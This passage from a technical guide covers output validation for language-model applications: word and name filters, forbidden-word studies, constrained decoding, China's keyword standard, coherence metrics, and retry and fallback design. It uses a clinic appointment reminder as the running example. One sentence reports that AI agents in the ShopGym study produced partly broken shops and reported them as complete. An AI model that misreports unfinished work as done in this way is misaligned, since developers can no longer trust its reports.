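The filter probably began as a response to false statements that reached users. ChatGPT's output had falsely stated that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also generated a false account of a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley. Ars Technica inferred that OpenAI filtered the other names because of similar complaints, but OpenAI did not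 confirm this. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reported that Zittrain had not asked for a block, and the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation worked normally.

A filter that blocks a name prevents both true and false statements about the person, and it affects everyone else with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Regeneration cannot solve this because every correct version of the list contains the name. A word list could not have blocked only the false claim about Hood, because that would require recognizing the claim in any wording.

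OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it removed the block in early December 2024. The other names remained blocked then. The New York Times found that a theater professor called David Mayer had faced blocked payments and disrupted travel for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether its block was connected to that case.

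### Why telling a model to avoid a word can fail

The clinic's prompt already includes an instruction to avoid restricted words. However, naming these words puts them in the prompt, where they can influence what the model writes next.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, uses a word it was told not to use. Rana published the study in January 2026 and later reran every experiment with corrected code. The corrected version uses 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model was told to answer with exactly one word and not to use the natural answer, in this case "Paris". Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in total, and counted an answer as a violation if it contained the forbidden word.

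Violations depended on how strongly the model leaned toward the word to begin with. Rana measured this inclination, P₀, as the probability that the model's answer began with the word when the prompt contained no ban. Where P₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers broke the ban. Where it was 0.8 or higher, 44% did. The following curve fits the results:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

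The curve gives 5% for P₀ = 0, 17% for P₀ = 0.5 and 45% for P₀ = 1. These are averages, and individual prompts varied widely around them.

Rana also took the model's answer to each prompt at temperature zero to see what the ban did inside the model, and the forbidden word appeared in 624 of these answers. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied, but by only 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since the model can hardly fail unless the word stays probable. More surprisingly, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, and also in 13% of the successes.

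These percentages imply that the ban raised the word's probability for about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. The model failed on about 41% of those, compared with 22% of the rest. Naming the word is therefore a risk factor, but it does not explain most failures. In the largest group, 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough. Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers, where some components raise the probability of the natural answer and others lower it.

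Rana suggests naming a category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities", but did not test whether this works. Rana also recommends filtering the output in safety-critical applications.

The study covers one small model and one-word answers, and the forbidden word was usually the right answer. A clinic's reminder is an easier case because it makes sense without the word "diabetes". GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that larger models also do better. Still, the link with P₀ suggests leaving the diagnosis out of the clinic's prompt, so that the model is less likely to write it. Revision with feedback raises the same concern, since Guardrails AI's error message names the competitor that the model should avoid.

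### Blocking words during generation

Constrained decoding can make a word impossible to produce, instead of asking the model to avoid it. At each step, the program that runs the model sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and draws from the remaining ones.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, compared this approach with several others using Taboo, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. The researchers took 194 Italian cards and asked two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, for descriptions of at most 30 words. They tested four ways to keep out the forbidden words:

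- **Prompting.** The prompt lists the forbidden words and bans them along with any word that has the same root.
- **Token blocking.** Before generation starts, the program compiles a list of tokens that overlap with the stems of the forbidden words, and it blocks those tokens throughout.
- **Backtracking.** The model writes freely until it completes a word. If the word's stem matches a forbidden one, the program deletes the word, blocks its first token at that position and lets the model continue from there.
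- **Internal steering.** The program identifies patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to the forbidden words and pushes the activity away from them at every step. The prompt does not mention the forbidden words.

A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, no related word and not the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
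|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Token blocking | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Both kinds of blocking almost eliminated the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which the prompt had not banned. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% under prompting. When the program blocked the obvious words, the model often used another obvious word not on the list. With reasoning, the same model did best with a plain instruction.

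The researchers also asked people to guess the target word from the descriptions, to test whether these were still informative. People guessed correctly in 38.1% of cases (24 of 63) when the program had blocked words during generation, 31.0% (9 of 29) with internal steering and 23.4% (15 of 64) with prompting. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking forces a model into precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it overly cautious and vague. The samples were small, so chance could account for much of the difference. When people described the words instead of a model, other people guessed 85% to 95% of them.

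Descriptions that complied with the restrictions did not always make sense. The researchers judged the description inappropriate in about 16% of the entries they examined. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma with blocking described a small, often salty drop of liquid, such as a tear. With internal steering, 45% of the descriptions that people saw switched from Italian to another language, mostly English, French or Spanish.

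Token blocking can also remove far more than the developer intended. One card, for an exclamation of surprise, listed "per la miseria" as a forbidden phrase. Because the phrase contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including one for "larghezza" ("width"). It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. Backtracking avoids most of this overblocking because it compares complete words, but it has to regenerate some passages.

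In the clinic, blocking every token that begins with "flu" would also prevent the model from writing "fluids". Part-word matching causes the same error, but the error is harder to notice with token blocking. A check that rejects "clear fluids" leaves a failed attempt in the log, whereas a model with blocked tokens writes something else, perhaps a less precise instruction, and the log shows no failure.

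A Taboo player tries to convey an idea without using the forbidden words, but the clinic wants to keep the diagnosis itself out of the message. If blocking "diabetes" leads the model to write "your blood sugar check-up", the message still discloses the condition. Blocking is suitable when the word itself is the problem, as with profanity or an internal code name.

### Keyword lists in China's standards

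Chinese standards come close to making keyword lists a legal requirement. The main one is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. It calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week.

The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism or spreading false and harmful information. The other nine are forms of discrimination. Each of the first eight needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the other nine needs at least 100. These minimums total 2,500, so a provider can decide how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

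The numbers appear in an appendix marked "for reference", which describes how to assess a service. It allows assessors to use keywords to test samples of training data and generated text. The main text is stricter, stating that providers "shall" use keywords, classifiers and other means to detect illegal or unhealthy user input. For models that run on a user's own device, providers "shall" also review the generated text with tools such as keyword libraries and update those libraries regularly. The standard contains no equally explicit rule about keyword checks on the output of models that run on a provider's servers.

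The whole standard is officially a recommendation, as the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions notes in its overview of the Chinese rules. However, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to file services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains, and the standard states that it supports this filing process. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, similarly described a 2024 predecessor as a standard for the security assessment that the measures require. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A provider that plans to file therefore has a strong reason to build the keyword library.

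The standard also limits false rejects. Providers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health. Assessors ask the model at least 300 of them, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A keyword filter is likely to make mistakes on these subjects, because a history question and a piece of propaganda can contain the same words. But the test measures refusals by the model, and the standard defines model-generated content as direct output that has not been "otherwise processed". A keyword filter added after the model could therefore block many more ordinary answers without affecting the result.

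## Coherence checks

The clinic's third check, for coherence, is harder to program than a character count or a word search, partly because "coherence" covers four properties. A coherent text is readable, avoids needless repetition, responds to the request, and is consistent with itself and its source. For each property, the table gives an example of a reminder that lacks it.

| Property | Faulty reminder | Usual measure | What computes it |
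|---|---|---|---|
| Readable language | "Appointment an midnight have Tuesday you." | Perplexity | A language model |
| No needless repetition | "Please do not eat after midnight. Please do not eat after midnight." | Share of repeated word sequences, or compression ratio | A rule |
| Relevance to the request | "Your library book is due on Tuesday 12 May." | Similarity of embeddings | An embedding model |
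| Consistency within the text | "Your appointment is in the morning. Please arrive at 4 pm." | Probability of contradiction | A trained classifier |
| Consistency with the source | "Your appointment is at 11:30", when the record has 10:30 | Probability that the source supports or contradicts the text | A trained classifier |

Of the four, only repetition is easy to detect with a rule. A dictionary lookup can reject invented words, but the jumbled sentence in the first row would pass because all its words are real.

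Toolkits check these properties separately, so a developer who installs only one check does not test coherence as a whole. The Guardrails AI catalogue has "Gibberish Text" for the first property, "Redundant Sentences" for the second and "QA Relevance LLM Eval" for the third, which prompts the model again to evaluate whether its first answer was relevant. "Logic Check" checks for inconsistencies within the text, and "Provenance NLI" compares the text with a source.

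### Repeated word sequences

To measure repetition, a program lists every sequence of n consecutive words in the text and counts how many are different:

repeated share = 1 − (number of different sequences / number of all sequences)

A text with no repeated sequence scores 0, and a text that repeats one phrase endlessly approaches 1. Suppose a model gets stuck while writing a reminder:

> Please do not eat after midnight.

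Another patient needs three appointments, and the model correctly lists them:

> Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. Tuesday 19 May at 10:30 in Room 4. Tuesday 26 May at 10:30 in Room 4.

Both texts have 24 words and therefore 22 three-word sequences. The loop contains only six different sequences, such as "Please do not" and "after midnight Please", so its repeated share is 1 − 6/22 = 0.73. The list contains 13 different sequences, because every date is new but sequences like "at 10:30 in" recur, so its repeated share is 1 − 13/22 = 0.41. A check that rejects everything above 0.3 would stop the loop, but it would also wrongly reject every draft of the list.

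Raising the limit to 0.5 would save the list but miss milder faults. The garbled reminder in the clinic's first table, which ends in "call to change" three times, scores only 0.14. Longer sequences solve one of these problems and not the other:

| Text | Share with three-word sequences | Share with eight-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting instruction four times | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| List of three appointments | 0.41 | 0 |
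| Garbled reminder | 0.14 | 0 |
| Maria's original reminder | 0 | 0 |

Every eight-word sequence in the list includes a date, so none occurs twice. But the garbled ending is only nine words long, too short to repeat a sequence of eight.

A person can tell the loop from the list by deleting every occurrence except the first and checking whether any information is lost. Only the list loses information, in this case two appointments. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) included this test in the instructions for a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which labeled long responses as loops or legitimate repetition. Human reviewers confirmed 1,000 of its 1,017 loop labels. Most of the other 17 responses were lists or step-by-step searches that still did useful work.

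The compression ratio is a related measure that does not require a choice of sequence length:

compression ratio = size of the text in bytes / size after compression

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier occurrence, so looping text shrinks far more than ordinary prose. The software for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, uses this to detect failed transcript segments. By default, it retries a segment at a higher temperature if the ratio of its original size to its compressed size is above 2.4. The ratio is less useful for a single reminder, because short texts compress poorly even when they repeat a phrase. It can also wrongly flag lists, which compress well too.

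### Setting a threshold

Each measure in this section produces a number, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict. Developers can set the threshold from labeled examples:

1. Collect outputs from the application and have people label each one as acceptable or faulty.
2. Compute the score of every text.
3. Choose a budget β for false rejects, such as 1%, and take the lowest threshold t that stays within it: (acceptable texts that score t or more) / (all acceptable texts) ≤ β.
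4. Apply the threshold to a second labeled set and count both kinds of error there, since the first set would make the check look better than it is.

Suppose the clinic has 200 acceptable reminders. Two of them list three appointments and score 0.41, and none of the others scores above 0.10. A budget of 1% allows two false rejects, so the threshold can be just above 0.10, which is low enough to catch the garbled reminder. But both false rejects are reminders for patients with several appointments, who would get the fallback every time. The clinic should therefore look at which texts the check rejects as well as how many.

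De Negri and colleagues used this kind of procedure, with a budget of 5%, on responses of up to 4,096 tokens from three small open models. A version of the repeated share caught 93% of the loops from the Swiss model Apertus-8B and at least 99% of those from the other two. It also flagged 5.2% to 5.6% of the new test responses that had no loop.

When faults are rare, a check with even a small false-reject rate can reject more acceptable responses than faulty ones. Apertus looped in 3.2% of the test responses. At the measured rates, the check would reject about 30 of the 32 loops in every 1,000 responses, along with 50 acceptable responses.

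The rate also depends on the kind of text. On programming and medical questions, which De Negri and colleagues had not used to set the threshold, the same check flagged only 0.6% of Apertus's acceptable responses. Developers should therefore label new examples when an application starts producing a different kind of text.

Flagging every response that reached the token cap was even simpler and worked better for endless loops. It caught all the loops and flagged at most 0.2% of the other responses, largely because the study counted a response as a loop only if it continued to the cap. An application that already discards responses cut off by the cap therefore needs a repetition check mainly for responses that repeat themselves a few times and then stop.

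### How often current models loop

Repetition was once a very common fault. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which almost 74% of texts ended in repetition at temperature zero.

Newer models rarely loop on ordinary tasks but can still do so on difficult ones. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 30 models or model settings on two standard benchmarks and on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, never looped on the standard benchmarks but looped on about 5% to 7% of the provoking tasks. The small open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on about 7% of the standard tasks and 62% of the provoking ones.

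Low temperature makes loops more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a small model trained on the output of a larger one looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model. Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, although the small model's answers remained longer than the larger model's. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Lowering the temperature to make outputs more predictable may therefore produce loops that the coherence check has to catch.

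Loops also occur in commercial services. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that 3% to 5% of requests ended in a loop when their software sent more than 100 at once. The model used up its token limit, and the service then returned the model's unfinished reasoning as the answer. This figure comes from one developer using a preview version, so it is not a general failure rate.

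Some developers now train models not to loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a short training stage that uses loops the models themselves produced. The training lowers the probability of the token that began each loop and raises the probabilities of other plausible tokens. A clinic's short reminder has a low risk of looping anyway, because it requires no long calculation.

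### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

The program calculates a text's perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token, then taking the exponential of the negative average. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones. Jumbled words are hard to predict and have a high perplexity, so a check can reject texts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

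Loops, by contrast, lower perplexity. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) examined a text that repeats "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place". The probabilities of the repeated words rose quickly toward 1, so the text became less surprising as the loop continued. A check that sets only an upper limit on perplexity would accept this text, so developers also need a lower limit or a separate repetition check.

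Normal perplexity does not prove that text is readable either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, used an older model, GPT-2-large, to measure the perplexity of human web text and the output of several small text generators. Human text scored 18.9 and text from LangFlow, an experimental generator, scored 19.0. Yet a model judge rated LangFlow's text an average of 0.5 out of 10 for coherence and quality, compared with 4.0 for the human text. The human rating is low partly because the researchers had packed web pages into pieces of fixed length. GPT-2-large's own text had a perplexity of only 6.7, so lower perplexity does not mean better text.

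### Similarity and contradiction

A relevance check compares the embedding of the output with that of the request or a source document, usually by cosine similarity, which competitor-name filters also use, and rejects the output if the similarity is below a threshold. The library-book reminder would probably fail, since its subject is far from a medical appointment. However, "Please eat before you come" and "Please do not eat before you come" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

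Detecting that conflict requires a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding how two statements relate. The classifier reads a premise and a second statement and gives probabilities for three labels: the premise implies the statement (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. To check a text for internal conflicts, the software runs the classifier on every pair of sentences and keeps the highest value:

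contradiction score = the maximum of P(contradiction | sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs of different sentences sᵢ and sⱼ

The order of the sentences in a pair can affect the result, so each pair is compared in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons for a five-sentence reminder. One failed comparison is enough to reject the text, so longer texts have more chances of being wrongly rejected.

Liu and colleagues tested how measures respond to different kinds of damage. They took 500 human texts and created versions with contradictions, reversed causes, shuffled words and other faults. For example, they changed "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time". They also made harmless paraphrases as a control. The table shows how far each damaged set differed from human text. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two undamaged sets.

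| Change to the texts | Perplexity | Similarity of MiniLM embeddings | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversed cause or relation | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Off-topic sentences | 1.8 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Repeated sentences | 62.4 | 18.9 | 42.6 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

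Perplexity changed sharply when text was shuffled or repeated, but it changed less for a contradiction than for a harmless paraphrase. Checks using embeddings from MiniLM, a small general-purpose model, detected sentences from other documents but not contradictions or reversed relations. Three newer embedding models also failed to detect reversed relations, even when instructed to represent the passage's logical coherence. UniEval, a trained text evaluator, detected neither contradictions nor reversed relations.

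These figures compare sets of 500 texts, in which small differences add up, so they do not show that a measure can reliably reject a single faulty message. But a measure that cannot detect contradictions across 500 texts is very unlikely to detect one in a single reminder.

### Model judges and human ratings

The judge in the table was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. It was prompted to rate each text's logical consistency, flow and overall quality from 0 to 10, and to ignore the topic and any cut at the end. It was the only one of the three measures to detect every kind of damage. Another Qwen model had written the contradictions, which might have made them easier to recognize, but that model had also written the harmless paraphrases, and these hardly changed the judge's ratings.

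Automatic coherence checks are better at detecting deliberately damaged texts than at matching human ratings of ordinary ones. Studies often measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the texts in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between a model judge's coherence scores and human ratings of coherence. The judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.90 with the same human ratings. The sample was evidently tiny, since even a correlation of 0.67 elsewhere in the study was not statistically significant. The study is therefore too small to establish how good such judges are, but it shows that a score labeled "coherence" may not measure what people mean by the word.

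Other results are somewhat more favorable. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a study of insurance claims, reports that model judges and embedding similarity agreed with human ratings more closely than the other automatic measures did. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which model judges outperformed older measures but had only low to moderate correlations with human ratings.

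Older measures do better at comparing whole systems. Liu and colleagues reused 3,240 human comparisons from 2021, covering eight versions and settings of GPT-2. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking of which systems made sense, and MiniLM embeddings had 0.90. But these systems differed widely in quality, whereas a check has to judge individual texts from one good model. *References Matter* (2025) found that measures that compare a summary with human-written ones correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings of individual summaries. The correlation was generally lower for text from language models than from older systems. A measure that worked on the clumsy output of 2020 may therefore have few faults left to detect in today's output.

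A developer who uses a model judge should test it on labeled examples from the application and set a threshold for its ratings, as with any other score. The judge should run last in a cascade of checks because each judgment requires another model call.

### Fluent errors and source checks

The checks in this section can detect that a text is incoherent, but not that a well-written statement is false. For example, a reminder with the wrong hour scores well on almost every measure. It repeats nothing, its sentences don't contradict each other, and its perplexity and embedding are nearly the same as those of the correct text. Even a perfect judge of coherence would accept it if shown only the reminder, because nothing in the message reveals the right time.

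A source-based check gives the classifier the missing information. The software uses sentences from the clinic's record as premises and looks for one that implies each sentence of the reminder:

support(sⱼ) = the maximum of P(entailment | source sentence i, sⱼ) over all source sentences i

The check rejects the reminder if any sentence has too little support in the record. "Your appointment is at 11:30" should fail because the record implies a different time, though comparing the time directly with the appointment book is more dependable. "Hello Maria" would also fail unless the developer exempts sentences that state no facts. The assistant for surgery patients described earlier uses a check of this kind.

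The check can only be as accurate as its source. If a receptionist entered 11:30 by mistake, a reminder that matched the record would pass the check but still give Maria the wrong time. The classifier can also make mistakes, particularly when a sentence combines several facts or words them very differently from the source.

A reminder can be incomplete even when the record supports every sentence in it. A version without the fasting instruction, for example, would pass the check. To find this omission, the software has to reverse the comparison and test whether the reminder supports the statement "The patient must not eat after midnight". Guardrails AI's "Saliency Check" similarly tests whether a summary covers the topics of its source. The clinic would still have to decide which parts of the record every reminder must include.

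## What happens after a failed check

When a check rejects a reminder, the software can ask the model for another text, edit the rejected text or send something else. Four settings determine what it does: the order of the checks, the failure action, the attempt budget and the fallback. This pseudocode shows where each setting takes effect.

```
quick_checks   = [length, restricted terms, repetition]
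slow_checks    = [model judge]
failure_action = "revise"        # or "regenerate"
budget         = 3
fallback       = template filled in from the appointment record

request = original prompt
previous_faults = none

repeat up to budget times:
    text = generate(request)
    faults = run every quick check on text
    if there are no faults:
        faults = run every slow check on text
    if a check crashed or timed out:
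        leave the loop
    if there are no faults:
        return text
    if failure_action is "revise":
        if faults are the same as previous_faults:
            leave the loop
        previous_faults = faults
        request = original prompt + text + message about faults

return fallback
```

The quick checks come first because they use almost no compute. The loop runs all of them even if one fails, so that a single message can list every fault. If it stopped at the first failure, a reminder that was too long and also contained "diabetes" could need two revisions instead of one.

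### Failure actions in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists eight failure actions. Suppose the restricted-term check has found "dose" in this reminder:

> Hello Maria, this is Northfield Clinic. You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. Please do not eat after midnight and skip your morning dose. To change the time, call 555-0142.

The table shows the result of each action if the check repairs texts by deleting the listed word, as the documentation's sample validator does.

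| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| `reask` | The model gets a message about the failed rule and writes a new reminder, which the software checks again |
| `fix` | The reminder goes out with "skip your morning ." |
| `fix_reask` | The software deletes "dose" and repeats the check. The text now passes, so the result is the same as for `fix` |
| `filter` | If the reminder is a single text, nothing remains. If it consists of separate fields, only the faulty field disappears |
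| `refrain` | The application gets an empty result |
| `noop` | The rejected reminder goes out unchanged, and the log records the failure |
| `exception` | The software raises an error, which the developer's code has to handle |
| `custom` | The developer's own function decides, for example by returning a template |

Deleting the word makes this reminder worse, because Maria still reads that she should skip something in the morning. With separate fields, `filter` would remove the whole preparation field, including the instruction not to eat, and the rest of the reminder would still read well.

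Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* lists `noop` as the default action. If a developer adds a check without choosing an action, a failure is logged but the patient still receives the rejected text. The result includes a field that shows whether validation passed, but the application has to read it.

Developers choose the action separately for each check. The clinic could use `noop` for reminders that are slightly too long and `exception` for those that name a condition. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complex applications because the developer's code can then respond differently to each kind of failure.

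### Regeneration, revision and repair by code

Regeneration suits occasional faults, such as a garbled sentence, because most new drafts will not have them.

At temperature zero, a new attempt usually returns the same rejected text, because the program does not draw tokens at random. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, therefore recommends changing the input before asking again. Developers can also raise the temperature for later attempts, as Whisper's software does. A cache can cause the same problem at any temperature. For example, the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use stores every answer and returns it when the same request is repeated, unless someone asks for a refresh.

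Revision with feedback changes the input, so it can also remove faults that recur in every draft. The simplest version adds each rejected text and the complaint about it to the conversation, so the third request contains two rejected texts. The sample code in Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* works this way. Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this build-up in *ShopGym*, where they use AI agents to program imitation online shops. They start a new agent for each attempt, and it reads the current code and only the latest feedback. In their experience, agents with a long history produced partly broken shops and reported them as complete.

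Repair by code needs no model call and gives the same result every time, but the code needs access to the correct text. Handschuh and colleagues allow such a repair only if it follows from trusted facts. Their rules forbid even converting the reply "ja" into "yes", because that would be a guess. By this standard, the clinic's software may replace a wrong 11:30 with the 10:30 in the appointment book, but it may not delete "dose", because no record shows what the rest of the sentence should then mean.

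### What to put in the feedback message

A useful message describes the fault and how to fix it. For the 379-character reminder, it could read: "This reminder has 379 characters, and the limit is 300. Shorten it by at least 79 characters. Keep the date, time, room, fasting instruction and telephone number." The last sentence is meant to stop the model from cutting the fasting instruction to save space.

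Handschuh and colleagues found that a model repaired punctuation errors in formal rules more often when the message named the fix. With such a message, the model produced a correct rule at the first request in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 with the message "expected ';'".

Published sample code often retries without telling the model what the check found. In Portkey's example, the check finds that a reply has five sentences and the maximum is two, but the retry code does not pass this result to the model. One version instructs the model to write "exactly 2 sentences", although the rule also allows one. Another instructs it only to "revise to meet the output requirements".

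A subtler fault in Guardrails AI's sample validator is that it deletes the banned words before it writes the message to the model. According to the documentation, the message for the input "damn you!" should quote that text, but the code would instead tell the model that " you!" contains toxic language.

The same message lists every banned word, including one that the model had not used. With the clinic's list, that could put hundreds of medical terms into the prompt. As Rana found, naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it. The size of this risk in feedback messages is uncertain, but the clinic can easily reduce it by prewriting a message for each part of its list without using the listed words, such as "Remove the advice about medication and keep the fasting instruction." To be more cautious, the clinic could leave out the rejected draft, which still contains "dose",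 and add "Do not give advice about medication" to the original prompt.

### The attempt budget

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability q, regardless of what happened before. All k attempts then fail with probability qᵏ. The software makes the second call only if the first attempt fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. The mean number of calls is therefore:

1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − qᵏ) / (1 − q)

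If each attempt fails independently with probability q = 0.12 and the service allows up to k = 3 attempts, the probability that all three fail is 0.12³ ≈ 0.0017, and the mean number of calls per message is 1.13. A service that sends 10,000 reminders a day would make about 11,340 calls and send about 17 fallbacks. With only one attempt per reminder, it would send about 1,200 fallbacks.

This calculation assumes that every reminder is equally likely to fail. But some always fail, like those with the Cold Spring Road address when the list includes "cold". Suppose 200 of the 10,000 reminders always fail, and each of the other 9,800 has a 10.2% chance of failing. The failure rate for first drafts is still 12%, but later attempts help much less.

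| Attempts made | Reminders still failing if all are alike | Reminders still failing if 200 always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 144 | 302 |
| 3 | 17 | 210 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 |

In the second case, raising the budget from three to ten would add about 1,400 calls a day, and only 10 more reminders would pass. At temperature zero, almost every reminder that fails once fails every time, so the number would stay near 1,200 whatever the budget.

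If some prompts are harder than others, a developer who puts the average failure rate into the simple formula will expect too few fallbacks, even if no prompt always fails. This is because the average of qᵏ over all prompts is never smaller than the average q raised to the power k.

This problem can be detected by logging the failure rate at each attempt. If all reminders are alike, the rate stays at 12%. In the second case, it rises from 12% at the first attempt to 25% at the second and 70% at the third, because reminders that cannot pass make up a growing share of those left. If the measured rates are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the share of reminders that fail all three attempts is exactly q₁ × q₂ × q₃, and the mean number of calls per reminder is 1 + q₁ + q₁q₂. The formulas also hold for revision with feedback, where the failure rate changes between attempts too.

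Long programs need a higher iteration limit than short messages because they can contain many separate faults. Savadikar and colleagues allow 30 iterations by default, and their shops needed 17 to 26.

### Stopping early with Critique and Repair

Handschuh and colleagues describe a bounded form of revision with feedback called Critique and Repair. It first uses rules to sort each failure into one of six kinds, because retrying is the right response to only some of them. The table gives a clinical example of each kind.

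| Failure | Clinic's example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The reminder has 379 characters | State the problem and ask again, up to a limit |
| Not grounded | The reminder mentions a parking fee that is not in the record | Reject the statement and record the reason |
| Not allowed | The reminder contains "dose" | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn |
| Incomplete | The fasting instruction is missing | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown |
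| Failed call | The model's server does not respond | Stop and record the reason |
| Plausible but wrong | The reminder gives the wrong room, and no check compares it with the record | Nothing in the reply reveals the fault, so it takes a source, a second reader or a person to find it |

Each repair is a new request with its own number, and the software keeps both the old and the new reply. In one recorded run, a model wrote a formal rule without its final full stop. The checker reported "expected '.'", and the second draft passed every test.

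The loop stops when it reaches the maximum number of attempts, or earlier if the checker returns the same message twice in a row. For the clinic on Cold Spring Road, it would stop after two calls, however high the maximum.

Stopping early can also abandon reminders that another attempt would have fixed. In the example above, 302 reminders fail twice. If all of them failed for the same reason both times, stopping there would save 302 calls, but 92 reminders that would have passed on the third attempt would go to the fallback. A repeated fault is a stronger reason to stop under revision, because the model has already received a description of the problem. Under regeneration the repeat may be chance, so the pseudocode applies the rule only to revision. The software should also compare the exact faults, including the restricted word found, because a general message about restricted terms would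 be identical for "dose" and "diabetes".

### Fallbacks

If no text passes, the clinic's safest fallback is a template that code fills in from the appointment record:

> Northfield Clinic: your appointment is on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. Please do not eat after midnight. To change the time, call 555-0142.

The code has to include the fasting instruction whenever the record lists it. The clinic should also test the template in advance and exempt its fixed wording from the restricted-term check. Otherwise, the check would also block the fallback because it contains the address on Cold Spring Road.

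Another option is to switch models, as in one of Portkey's samples, which tries three in turn. This helps if the first model is at fault, but not if the check rejects every correct text. Another sample returns the last rejected text with a warning once all attempts have failed. The clinic could accept this only for minor faults.

Whether another fallback is suitable depends on who is waiting for the output. An error message works in a chat window, where the user can try again, but a patient who never receives a reminder may miss the appointment. Staff could write the failed reminders by hand, though 210 a day would take far more time than the 17 that the simple formula predicts.

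### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a check produces no usable result because its server is down, it takes too long or its output is unreadable. The software then either releases the text unchecked (failing open) or withholds it (failing closed).

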